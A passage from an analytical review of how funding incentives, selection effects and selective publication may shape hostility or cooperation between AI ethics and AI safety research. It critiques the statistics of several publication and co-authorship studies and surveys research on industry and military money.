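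In their model, every charity divides its time between fundraising and its project. What it achieves is the money for the project multiplied by the time left to work on it, so a charity that only raises money achieves nothing. In a simple version with two charities, this is

output = (*y* − *d* × *z*) × (1 − *y*)

where *y* is the share of time the charity spends on fundraising, *z* is its rival's share, and *d* is how strongly the rival's fundraising reduces its donations.

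Suppose *d* is 0.5. If each charity does what is best for itself, both spend two thirds of their time on fundraising and each has an output of 0.111. If they agree to maximise their combined output, both spend half their time on fundraising and each has an output of 0.125, which is 12.5% more. But each then has an incentive to break the agreement, because a charity that secretly raises its fundraising to 62.5% of its time increases its own output to 0.141, while the other's falls to 0.094.

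Aldashev and colleagues assume that the partner can respond, so once one charity leaves, the other also raises more money, and both end up at 0.111. A charity that foresees this has no reason to leave. With more than two charities, stability depends on what the others do after one leaves. If one departure dissolves the alliance, all the charities return to wasteful competition, and that prospect deters them from leaving. If the remaining members continue to hold back on fundraising, leaving becomes more attractive. Aldashev and colleagues think that most real umbrella associations work in the second way, which helps explain why full coordination is rare.

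The value of *d* is high when donors already know the issue, charities can target them precisely and the projects look similar. Alliances are then more stable, because a charity that leaves provokes a costly response. After a famous earthquake, for example, charities can often run a joint appeal. When the issue is new, the targeting is poor and the projects look very different, alliances are extremely hard to sustain. The value of *d* can also be negative. An appeal from Greenpeace may make someone care more about the environment and then give to the World Wildlife Fund. When *d* is negative, each charity would prefer its rivals to do the fundraising.

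These conditions have mixed implications for ethics and safety. Large foundations know about AI and receive detailed proposals, so the groups can target them well. But a foundation that sees human extinction and biased welfare decisions as unrelated problems will also see the projects as very different, which would make an agreement between the groups fragile. A foundation that sees both as failures to control powerful software might make an agreement easier.

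This theory is compatible with Zald and McCarthy's view that differences help organisations cooperate, because the two concern different kinds of difference. Two groups can have different skills and still look to a donor as if they serve the same purpose. An ethics researcher who interviews patients and a safety researcher who examines a model's internals could propose a joint project on hospital AI to a foundation. Under both theories, this is probably the situation that most favours cooperation.

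The model of Aldashev and colleagues covers only part of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's question, because charities can agree to spend less on fundraising without working together. A similar agreement between research groups could reduce attacks in grant applications without leading to any joint papers.

### Three ways to pay two groups

The following example uses invented numbers to compare three ways of funding an ethics group and a safety group. In this example, each group cares only about getting as much money as possible.

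**A. Separate funders.** Each group has its own funder, which pays 10 for a distinct agenda and 6 for a joint one, so both groups choose distinct agendas. Neither has a reason to attack the other, so they disengage.

Suppose the funders raise the payment for joint work to 11, but pay nothing to a group whose partner backs out. Both groups would gain by working together, yet each might still choose the safe 10 because it cannot be sure what the other will do. Higher pay makes joint work possible here, but somebody still has to bring the groups together and get both to commit.

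**B. One shared pot.** Both groups now depend on the same funder, which pays them 8 each if they cooperate. If one attacks the other's reputation while the other keeps cooperating, the attacker gets 10 and its target gets 4. If both attack, the funder loses some confidence in the whole area and pays them 6 each. Each cell of the table lists the ethics group's payment first and the safety group's second.

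| | Safety group cooperates | Safety group attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics group cooperates | 8, 8 | 4, 10 |
| Ethics group attacks | 10, 4 | 6, 6 |

The ethics group does better by attacking, whether the safety group cooperates or attacks. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the safety group cooperates, and 6 instead of 4 if the safety group attacks. The safety group faces the same choice, so both attack and get 6, although both would have preferred the 8 they would get by cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the temptation to break the fundraising agreement has the same structure.

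The outcome can change if the funder makes grants repeatedly. Suppose each group cooperates until the other attacks, and then attacks in every later round. An attacker gains 2 now but loses 2 in each later round, so attacking stops being profitable once the chance of another round is above 50%. A steady programme may therefore produce less hostility than a single large pot, even if both pay the same amount per round. This matters for the fortunes that AI companies' founders and staff have promised to give away, because a foundation could spend them over many years or all at once.

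A funder could also fine a group that attacks its rival. Any fine above 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other group does. But a funder would struggle to distinguish an attack on a rival's reputation from justified criticism of the rival's research, and a group that feared the fine might keep quiet about a real flaw.

**C. A pot for joint work only.** The funder pays 8 to each group that takes part in a joint project and nothing for separate work. This removes the reward for staying apart. But the funder pays the same whether the researchers learn each other's methods and write down where they disagree, or just put both fields' names on the application, divide the money and work separately.

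If a funder pays each group 8, and real bridging takes time and effort worth 3 while bridging in name takes only 1, a group nets 5 from a real project and 7 from a nominal one. Both groups will choose the nominal project unless the funder checks. If groups that are caught lose the whole payment, the funder has to catch more than a quarter of nominal projects before real bridging becomes the better choice. Counting shared authors or joint events won't be enough, because a nominal project can have plenty of both. A reviewer would have to check whether the researchers engaged with each other's positions, which is the engagement half of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scoring.

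### Selection without corruption

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that industry funding can bias a research community through selection alone, even if every researcher remains honest. The argument requires only that researchers use different methods and that the system rewards merit.

A company looks for researchers whose methods already tend to give results it likes. It funds them without asking them to change anything, and with more staff and equipment they publish more. Universities and journals treat this output as a sign of merit, so the funded researchers get better jobs and train more students. New researchers copy the methods of successful ones, and the company's preferred method spreads.

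In a hypothetical field of ten labs, five study AI systems with automated tests and five interview the people those systems affect. Each lab publishes ten papers a year, so each method accounts for 50% of the papers. A funder that prefers automated tests then gives the five labs that use them enough funding to double their output. Those labs now publish 100 papers a year and the interviewers still publish 50, so the share of papers based on automated tests rises to 67%.

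Suppose that all ten labs close and new ones replace them. If the new labs copy methods in proportion to published papers, two thirds of them will use automated tests on average. The funder again doubles those labs' output, and the share of papers using automated tests rises to 80%. After another full replacement, it reaches 89%. Real fields change more slowly. If only two of the ten labs close, and which two close is unrelated to the method the funder chose, the share after one replacement is about 70%.

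The shift in this example is visible only in the make-up of the field. Each lab keeps its methods, and nobody has hidden a result or changed an opinion to please the funder. Conflict-of-interest disclosure rules would not prevent it, and interviews would reveal no pressure. The shift could last after the funder leaves if new researchers keep copying what most papers do.

Holman and Bruner argue that independent public money, the obvious remedy, can make the bias worse unless it comes with additional restrictions. Suppose that in the first year of the example, a research council with no preference between the methods gives grants to the five most productive labs, all of which already have the funder's money. The grants double their output again, so they publish 200 papers against the interviewers' 50, and automated tests account for 80% of the papers before a single lab has closed. The council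 has treated earlier funding as evidence of merit. It could avoid this by reserving part of its budget for each method or by taking a lab's previous funding into account.

Selection could widen the gap between AI ethics and AI safety even if no funder dislikes joint work. Joint projects take time because researchers have to learn each other's terms and methods. If funders reward the number of papers per dollar, labs that avoid joint work will look more productive and attract more imitators. This could explain the difference in methods that Silva and Oduro found, but so could an older difference in training. Holman and Bruner show that a field can become biased in this way, but they don't show that any particular field has.

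### Selective sharing of results

Money can also influence what outsiders believe about honest research. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner model this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), which draws on the history of the tobacco industry. Scientists in the model compare two options, one of which is slightly better, and share their results with each other. Policymakers hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the results that happen to favour the worse option. Even as the scientists reach the right conclusion, the propagandist can make the policymakers more and more confident in the wrong one without inventing any data.

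Small studies make it much easier for a donor to mislead policymakers by publishing selectively. Suppose that teams with members from both fields find more faults than single-field teams in 60% of AI systems, and a donor who dislikes joint work pays for comparisons on 100 systems. If the donor funds twenty studies of five systems each, about six will show the joint team losing more often than it wins, just by chance. With four studies of 25 systems each, the expected number of misleading results is only 0.6. The donor can publish the six misleading results from the small studies, withhold the other fourteen, and lead policymakers to think that joint work fails.

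The same method could increase hostility between the fields. Each side's supporters could circulate the other side's weakest papers and never mention its good ones. Researchers who knew the other field only through these papers would reasonably think badly of it. Detecting this would require studying which papers appear in newsletters and policy briefs and which ones donors' staff share, as well as what researchers publish.

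### Convictions, divided funders and shared threats

The payment examples assume that researchers care only about money, which is false, since many people in both fields could earn more elsewhere. A researcher who finds personal attacks dishonest will be reluctant to make them, and this reluctance works like the fine in example B. A researcher who believes that the other field is dangerous may attack it even if doing so loses them money.

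Conviction doesn't rule out competition, however. Sharp's *Existential Angst and Identity Rethink* found in a series of case studies that nonprofits competed for funding but, when they had to confront the idea of competition, reinterpreted it to fit their values. If AI researchers do the same, asking them whether they attack rivals for money would reveal little, because they could sincerely answer no and still behave as the theory predicts.

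A funder is unlikely to change the mind of a researcher with strong convictions, but it can decide whether that researcher gets a larger lab, so selection becomes more important. Holman and Bruner's argument therefore holds even if most researchers are sincere, because it depends on researchers continuing to use their own methods.

Disagreement among funders can weaken selection. If a second funder had doubled the output of the five interviewing labs, each method would have returned to 50% of papers. But several funders with different views may still neglect the same kind of work. Suppose four labs work on safety, four on ethics and two on joint projects, and all publish at the same rate. One funder doubles the output of the safety labs and another doubles that of the ethics labs. The joint share of papers falls from 20% to 11%, then to 6% after one generation of copying.

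Zald and McCarthy expect rival organisations to cooperate when outside pressure threatens the existence of several at once. In 1964, for example, Republican student groups joined left-wing ones in opposing the University of California's attempt to restrict political organising on its Berkeley campus. Cuts to all public research on AI's harms could similarly unite ethics and safety researchers, who already agree that technology companies neglect their responsibilities. A cut to ethics research alone might divide them, because safety groups could gain by staying quiet.

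*Bases of Organizational Competition and Cooperation* argues that perception and social categories help determine whether similar organisations compete or cooperate, and that they are not naturally hostile. It also raises the possibility that theories of competition are partly self-fulfilling, because people who learn them start to act on them. Bristow and colleagues worried that the "ethics versus safety" binary could be self-fulfilling in the same way. For example, a foundation that expects the two fields to fight might fund them through separate programmes to avoid conflict, and so give each group the incentives described in example A.

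## Publication studies of the divide between ethics and safety

If funding encourages hostility, researchers with different funders should write differently about the other field. Testing this requires a measure of how each paper treats the other field and a record of who funded the paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have produced such a measure, and Roytburg and Miller have mapped who writes papers with whom, but nobody seems to have added data on funders.

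### Counting confrontation and bridging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,550 papers up to July 2025, though they give the total as 3,555 when they discuss limitations. The ethics half consists of all 1,770 papers in the FAccT and AIES proceedings. For the safety half, they combined 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 from a list of 35 labs and some individual researchers.

A language model then scored each paper's engagement and integration from 1 to 4. It used the title, the abstract and, for all but 19 papers, the full text, and had to supply quotations and a short rationale. The scale has no middle value because an uncertain model may default to one. Borrowing the other field's methods did not count as engagement under the instructions, so an ethics paper about training models on human ratings would score 1 unless it also discussed safety researchers' positions or the relationship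 between the fields.

| Engagement mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) | 32 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) | 59 |
| Disengagement | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.4% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Some of these ethics papers argue that worries about losing control of AI assume it works better than it does, and others argue that talk of extinction hides harm that is already happening. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to fall into coexistence or bridging. All three differences are statistically significant, though the difference for bridging is only narrowly so (p = 0.035).

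The safety figures for both confrontation and bridging may be too low, so they don't show that ethics researchers are four times as hostile as safety researchers. Ethics researchers can publish a critical essay at FAccT, whereas a safety researcher with a similar complaint might well put it in a blog post, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts. They also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research, although they call it a natural candidate for bridging.

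The label "radical confrontation" also covers milder papers than its definition suggests. Any paper with an engagement score of at least 3 and an integration score of at most 2 qualifies, so the label can apply to a paper that criticizes the other field politely and acknowledges its concerns but keeps them separate. A model coded the positions that the 163 papers in the three rarer modes took on particular risks and remedies. Only 1.36% of the 1,254 entries contested the risk or remedy, while about 71% endorsed it and most of the rest accepted it with conditions.

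Confrontation and bridging papers discuss similar subjects. About 44% of each deal with how to anticipate catastrophe and whether the usual framing of it is right, compared with 21% of coexistence papers. Subject matter alone therefore does not seem to explain well why some papers are confrontational and others try to bridge the divide. But the sample has only 32 confrontation papers, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

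### How reliable are the scores?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked by hand all 172 papers that the model had first placed in a rarer mode, plus 100 random papers from the disengaged group. They used Cohen's kappa to measure their agreement with the model, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read the model's rationale and changed their own score if they found the rationale convincing. Kappa then rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, and 163 papers remained in the rarer modes.

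They describe this as independent human verification, but only the lower figures come from independent judgments. Someone who has just read a well-written argument for a score of 3 is more likely to give a 3. The revision may also have corrected real mistakes, since a person can miss a passage that the model quoted. Another rater who never saw the rationales could help show how much of the improvement was genuine.

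The humans and the model agreed only weakly on integration, and initially less than on any other score. This is a particular problem for the funding question because, among papers with high engagement, the integration score alone separates confrontation from bridging. A change from 2 to 3 moves a paper from the first category to the second.

The model was also given the corpus each paper came from, so that it could identify the "other" field. This label could have affected its scores, for instance by making it more likely to rate FAccT papers as critical. Rescoring a sample with the labels swapped would be an easy way to check.

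The disengaged group had the least thorough check, which covered 100 of its nearly 3,400 papers. Even if all 100 were classified correctly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 100 missed papers. That is many compared with the 163 that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found.

Most of the 95.4% of papers classed as disengaged don't mention the other field at all, which need not mean a refusal to engage with it. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Another 21% of ethics papers and 34% of safety papers refer to it but still count as disengaged. Subject matter probably explains part of the silence. About a fifth of disengaged papers deal with robustness, such as how well a model performs on deliberately misleading inputs, while none of the 91 bridging and confrontation papers do.

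A better measure of refusal would take papers to which the other field's work is clearly relevant, such as papers about whose values a model should follow, and count how many don't mention that work.

The fields also show signs of moving closer together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the language of titles and abstracts year by year and found that it had grown more similar, mainly because safety papers had come to resemble ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound more alike.

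### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration instead of content. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords. Many of the matches were irrelevant, with false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics in a test on 225 examples, so they used a language model to filter the 11,831 matches down to 6,442. The model worked much better than keywords alone. Two people checked 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

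Roytburg and Miller report that in a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. They label an author as safety if the keywords in their papers are only safety terms, ethics if they are only ethics terms, and mixed otherwise.

The 83.1% figure appears not to count mixed authors as a separate group, although they make up 51% of the network. It can be reproduced from the links of safety and ethics authors alone. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors. So for every link between the fields, there were 2.77 within safety (73.5 ÷ 26.5) and 2.14 within ethics (68.2 ÷ 31.8). That makes about 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller must have either dropped mixed authors from this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Either way,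 the figure doesn't separately show the people most likely to connect the fields.

Chance also accounts for much of the 83.1%. Because the two groups are similar in size, about 51% of links would have stayed within one field if the same authors had paired up without regard to field.

The labels also inflate the figure. If two people wrote both of their papers together, they have the same keywords and automatically get the same label, so their link counts as evidence of separation. Roytburg and Miller estimated chance by shuffling the labels among authors, but this does not correct the problem because shuffling removes the automatic match between co-authors. A fairer test would label each person in a pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote without the other.

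Roytburg and Miller's measure of distance allows a clearer comparison with chance. A safety author and an ethics author are one step apart if they have written a paper together, two steps apart if they share a co-author, and so on. In the real network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% in networks where the field labels are shuffled. The fields are therefore slightly further apart than chance would predict. The preprint of the study gives the figures for pairs within each field.

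| Pairs connected within | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a random safety author than to a random ethics author. Ethics researchers are sparsely connected to one another, at least at these conferences, so some of their apparent distance from safety researchers reflects a distance from researchers in both fields. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field pairs and the average for same-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

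Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But they still lie on 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect almost everybody. Removing the 50 best-connected authors cuts the share to 13.2% in the real network and 14.1% in the shuffled ones. The connections between ethics and safety are fragile, but probably not much more so than others in AI research.

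Many of the "safety" authors may also not work on safety in the sense that matters for the dispute. Silva and Oduro reclassified 4,317 of the same papers under a narrower definition and agreed with 81.1% of the ethics labels but only 27.3% of the safety labels. They put 31.0% of the papers first labelled safety under reliability, which includes robustness and uncertainty, and 32.1% under general machine learning. Neither definition is wrong, but someone who improves a model's handling of unusual images may never have applied to a safety donor or heard of the dispute. The network may partly reflect how seldom ethics researchers write papers with machine-learning engineers, which is less surprising and has less to do with how philanthropists fund AI safety.

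An author can also be labeled mixed without any interest in the other field, because "validation" is on the safety list and "copyright" is on the ethics list. The 51% estimate of how many researchers work across the divide is therefore unreliable, like the 83.1% estimate of how many stay on one side.

### Arguments outside papers

Much of the conflict happens in venues that neither study covered. According to *Measuring the Machine*, the two communities argue on Twitter/X and in other public media, in conference discussions, and through public wagers between opposing researchers. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they may miss fast changes on social media and forums such as LessWrong.

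This gap could hide an effect of funding. A researcher might write a measured paper for reviewers but post a scornful thread for followers, some of whom are donors. If hostility attracts money mainly by attracting public attention, the effect would appear in threads rather than papers. The 32 confrontation papers are therefore better evidence of what peer reviewers accept than of how much the communities fight.

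### Adding the missing funders

Roytburg and Miller say that separate "funding streams" help sustain the divide, but their data do not include information on funders. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explicitly exclude private funding from their analysis. No study from 2026 appears to have linked funding acknowledgements to the papers analysed in either study.

Matching papers to their funders is feasible. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) linked about 49,800 AI papers to their funding agencies, though it warns of matching errors. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) checked 17 position papers on AI and society for their authors' ties to companies. Ethics papers are easier to start with because FAccT required a detailed funding disclosure in the final version of its 2023 papers, according to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*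 (2024). Many safety papers are preprints, which often have no such requirement.

Confrontation is so rare, however, that even perfect funding records might not give an answer. Suppose the 1,770 ethics papers divide evenly between industry, philanthropic and state funding, with 590 papers each. If the confrontation rate is 1.48% with one kind of funder and twice that, 2.96%, with another, the expected counts are about 9 and 17 papers. The difference between the two rates is 1.48 percentage points, and its standard error is

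√[(0.0148 × 0.9852 + 0.0296 × 0.9704) ÷ 590] ≈ 0.0086,

or 0.86 points. To reach the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference has to be about 1.96 standard errors, or 1.68 points. That is more than the true difference of 1.48, so the study would usually miss it. It would detect a real doubling only about 40% of the time. If the researchers compared all three pairs of funders and corrected for the extra tests, this would fall to about 25%.

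An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the confrontation rate in ethics papers would require roughly 1,555 papers per funder type, or 4,665 in total, which is more than two and a half times the ethics corpus. With the existing 590 per type, the rate would have to nearly triple, to about 4.2%, for the same chance of detection. Detecting a doubling in safety papers would require even more, about 6,900 per funder type, because their confrontation rate is only 0.34%.

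Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask about confrontation versus bridging, so another option is to exclude the disengaged papers, which leaves 26 confrontation and 21 bridging papers in ethics. With so few papers, the test would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as philanthropic funding for 30% of one group and 70% of the other. A result of "no significant difference" from either test would be very weak evidence about whether funding matters.

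Funders have to be compared within each field. Pooling the two fields would give a larger sample, but it would create a worse problem by confusing the effect of funding with the difference between the fields. If 80% of industry-funded papers were about safety, 80% of state-funded papers were about ethics, and funding had no effect on anyone, the confrontation rate would still be 0.57% for industry and 1.25% for the state, because ethics papers confront more often. State funding would appear to double confrontation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data are open to this error because they gathered most of their safety papers from named organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so their collection method partly determined the mix of funders.

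A dataset that could answer the question would need, for each paper:

- every acknowledged funder, with the size and starting date of the grant where known;
- each author's employer, because a company salary may not appear in the acknowledgements;
- donated computing power and privileged access to models;
- the authors' disciplines, the venue and the year;
- engagement and integration scores from at least two people who know neither the funder nor each other's scores.

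Employers should also have their own entry because a company salary could affect who is willing to work with a researcher, whatever the company wants. Some of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed doubted that industry research is neutral, and one suspected that the safety community is prejudiced against traditional academia.

The dates would let researchers compare the same authors' papers before and after their first grant from a particular funder. Confrontational papers are again too rare for this. At a rate of 1.48%, an author with ten papers would be expected to have written 0.15 of them. References to the other field are much more common, appearing in about 25% of ethics papers. With 590 papers per funder type, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 32%. This could show whether funding is associated with not mentioning the other field. To study hostility, researchers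 would have to add the same authors' blog and social media posts, where it may be common enough to count.

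## Publication studies of industry and military money

Several teams have studied company money in AI research as a whole by counting how many researchers or papers have company ties. Some also checked whether company papers differ from others in subject or citations. None measured how ethics and safety researchers treat each other, so the results are only indirect evidence about hostility between the two fields.

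### How much company money reaches researchers

For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla used websites and CVs to find out which of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A wider measure, "any financial tie", also counted past jobs, internships and PhD funding from the companies.

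| Group of professors | Direct funding known for | Company grant or award | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 149 of 267 | 52% | 84% |
| AI | 83 of 135 | 58% | 88% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 33 of 49 | 58% | 97% |

The study is best known for the 58% and 97% in the bottom row, but the row above, for AI professors in general, is just as important. Professors who had written about ethics were no more likely to have a company grant than AI professors in general. They were more likely to have some financial tie, but with only 33 people in the group, the gap between 88% and 97% amounts to about three professors. The 88% is also less reliable because part of the university breakdown behind it repeats the ethics figures. Companies fund AI professors widely, and there is no sign in these figures that companies single out the ones who write about ethics.

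The true share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 16 ethics authors with unknown funding had a company grant, to 71%, if all of them did. The group leaves out lawyers, philosophers and sociologists, who write much of the work at FAccT, and includes anyone with even one ethics paper since 2015.

Counts of papers give much lower figures. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three large machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. Among papers whose authors all worked at universities, 15 to 20% named a company in the acknowledgements. Only three of the 10,772 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. The search could not distinguish company grants from thanks to individual employees, so the true share with company funding is probably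 lower. Hagendorff and Meding also counted Toronto's Vector Institute as a company, although governments provide most of its money.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, by Max Martin Gnewuch and colleagues, examines papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10% of them had company funding. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The funding information comes from the publication database Scopus, which takes it mainly from acknowledgements, so these figures omit company money that authors did not acknowledge.

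The 58% and 10% figures are compatible because the first covers whole careers and the second covers single papers. If every paper had an independent 10% chance of company funding, 57% of researchers would have received company money at least once by their eighth paper. *The Grey Hoodie Project* counts a professor who won a small Google award in 2010 as company-funded, even if public grants have paid for all their research since. Career figures therefore show how normal company money is, but they greatly overstate how much research depends on it at any one time.

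### Do company papers differ in content?

For *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) started with 1,771 firms that held at least one American AI patent. Of the 519 that had published AI research between 2010 and 2022, only 34.5% had published anything on responsible AI. The 100 leading firms also devoted a smaller share of their AI papers to responsible AI than 100 leading universities did.

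Company researchers are prominent in responsible AI research. From 2018 to 2022, between 20% and 23% of papers at three responsible AI conferences, including FAccT and AIES, had a company author. Half of the 50 most cited papers from those conferences had one, and six had only company authors. A few firms, mainly Google, Microsoft and IBM, account for much of this work.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the subjects of 391 abstracts written only by company researchers with those of 10,408 written only by university researchers. They grouped the abstracts by vocabulary in several ways and got similar results each time. Company papers concentrated on explainability, model accuracy and mathematical definitions of fairness. University papers dealt more with accountability, human rights, the environment and effects on society. Both groups wrote about privacy.

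This difference in content need not come from money. The university papers came from many departments, including philosophy and law, whereas AI firms mostly hire engineers and computer scientists. A fairer test would compare computer scientists at companies with those at universities. The study also sorted authors by employer, so a professor with a large Google grant counted as a university author. It therefore provides little evidence about how company grants affect academics.

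The study's definition of responsible AI also makes it harder to compare ethics and safety. Ahmed and colleagues trained their classifier on papers from FAccT, AIES and a smaller conference, EAAMO, so it selects work that resembles AI ethics. It also used the name of the journal or conference as an input. The classifier could easily miss company research on how to keep powerful models under control, particularly if the company posted it on its own website without peer review. The finding that companies publish little on responsible AI is therefore much better supported for ethics than for safety.

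Hagendorff and Meding seem to contradict Ahmed and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Hagendorff and Meding searched company and university papers for terms such as "fairn", "privacy", "security" and "AI safety". The share of papers with at least one of these terms differed by only 3.1 percentage points between the two groups, and they concluded that universities have no ethical superiority over companies. Their search covered the full text and the reference list, so a paper on faster image recognition would count if it cited one article with "privacy" in the title. Company and university researchers may well mention social questions about equally often in ordinary machine-learning papers and still study different things when those questions are the main subject, which is what Ahmed and colleagues measured.

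Gnewuch and colleagues looked at citations instead of words.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations received | Average age of cited work | Citations that go to ten main fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 4.79 years | 77% |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 4.92 years | 75% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 5.03 years | 72% |

Papers with company funding received about twice as many citations as papers with other funding. The other differences are small. For example, the age of cited work differs by about three months between company-funded and unfunded papers. The ten fields appear to be those that company-funded papers cite most, which biases the last column towards those papers.

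The paper's title also attributes "greater insularity" to company-funded research, meaning that company-funded papers cite one another too much. But this research was less insular than publicly funded or unfunded research, if insularity means a preference for citing work with the same type of funding. Company-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than other papers cite them, and this gap is larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded papers.

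Another of its headline results exaggerates the citation gap. Gnewuch and colleagues report that 12% of company-funded papers have a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. They appear to have divided each group's h-index by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. It grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this method favors smaller groups. Suppose that in two groups, the share of papers with at least *c* citations is 10 ÷ *c*. A group of 1,000 papers then has an h-index of 100, or 10% of its papers, and a group of 4,000 has an h-index of 200, or 5%, although its papers are cited just as often. The medians in the table avoid this problem.

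Funding also explains little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

### Dependence on company models

Researchers can depend on a company without receiving money from it. For *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) read 100 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing, and recorded which datasets, earlier results and pre-trained models each paper relied on. A pre-trained model has already learned from a large body of text, at a cost few universities can afford, and other researchers adapt it to their own tasks.

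Of the 100 papers, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, and companies had made nearly all of these models. University teams and teams with a company author relied on them at the same rate, 86%. Aitken and colleagues also found that in every category, most of the key 2022 works these papers cited had a company author. They call this more than three times the expected level, because 13.3% of that year's papers in the main archive of language-processing research had one.

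That comparison is too harsh because the archive includes many smaller venues. In Aitken and colleagues' EMNLP sample, 44% of papers had a company author, so it is unsurprising that most citations were to company work. The reliance on company models is a firmer finding because it doesn't depend on a baseline.

Aitken and colleagues state that reliance is not proof of capture. Whether reliance gives a company any power over a researcher depends on the type of access. A company can't easily take back a model it has released for download, even if a researcher uses it to write a critical paper. But it can end access to an unreleased model or to internal data at any time, so a researcher who needs that access next year has a reason to be careful. The survey did not separate these types of access. It included only three ethics papers, so it cannot show whether dependence on company models changes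 what people write about ethics.

### A company-funded audit at FAccT

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, closely examined one paper, a fairness audit that FAccT published in 2021. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants, paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its product. The company gave them access to its source code, and they agreed to examine only certain criteria that it had set. Four of the audit's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive, who was listed last, a place that often goes to the senior author.

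The company's money came with a limit on content, so the researchers could report honestly on every question they asked and still leave out the ones that mattered most to rejected applicants. Young and colleagues argue that publication at FAccT then certified the product to outsiders. The counterargument is that without the agreement, nobody outside the company would have seen the code. A narrow audit can be better than none if readers know who set its limits, and the published paper disclosed the arrangement.

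A single case, which Young and colleagues chose because it was troubling, can't show how common such arrangements are. They also argue more broadly that company ties push FAccT towards technical fixes and away from the people whom algorithms harm. They cite a survey of 60 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers, in which one respondent said that some questions are difficult to ask inside industrial research. The comment suggests that some questions go unasked, but it doesn't show how widespread this is.

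Their own paper counts against the strongest version of the argument, because FAccT published this critique of sponsorship at its 2022 conference, which Microsoft sponsored (Microsoft, 2022). Microsoft had 17 papers accepted there and listed nine of its people on the steering committee. The following year, FAccT included the critique in a review of its sponsorship policy (FAccT, 2023). Sponsorship might still affect which papers people write, but we can't tell that from a list of accepted papers.

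### Military money

The citation study by Gnewuch and colleagues groups all public and non-profit funders together, so it cannot separate defence ministries from research councils or charities. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), David Gray Widder, Sireesh Gururaja and Lucy Suchman studied military funding directly by reading the US Department of Defense's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, focusing on those addressed to AI researchers.

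They argue that calls for "basic research" still enlist academics in military aims, and that the label lets researchers avoid thinking about how the armed forces might use their work. They also describe a recurring pattern in which funders praise the progress of military technology, admit that a problem remains, and cite it as a reason to fund more research.

A funder writes a call for proposals before awarding any money, so the text is good evidence of what the funder wants but weaker evidence of how the money affects research. A robotics lab might add a paragraph about battlefields to a project it had already planned, win the grant and carry on as before. Measuring the effect would require comparing the calls with the papers that followed, and the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out.

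The funding calls also do not show how grantees treat the other field. A call for reliable targeting software could plausibly fund research on whether the system works as intended, which interests safety researchers, but not on whether anyone should build it or who is responsible for the deaths it causes. That would encourage the two fields to work separately, but no one appears to have tested this.

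### The case for company money

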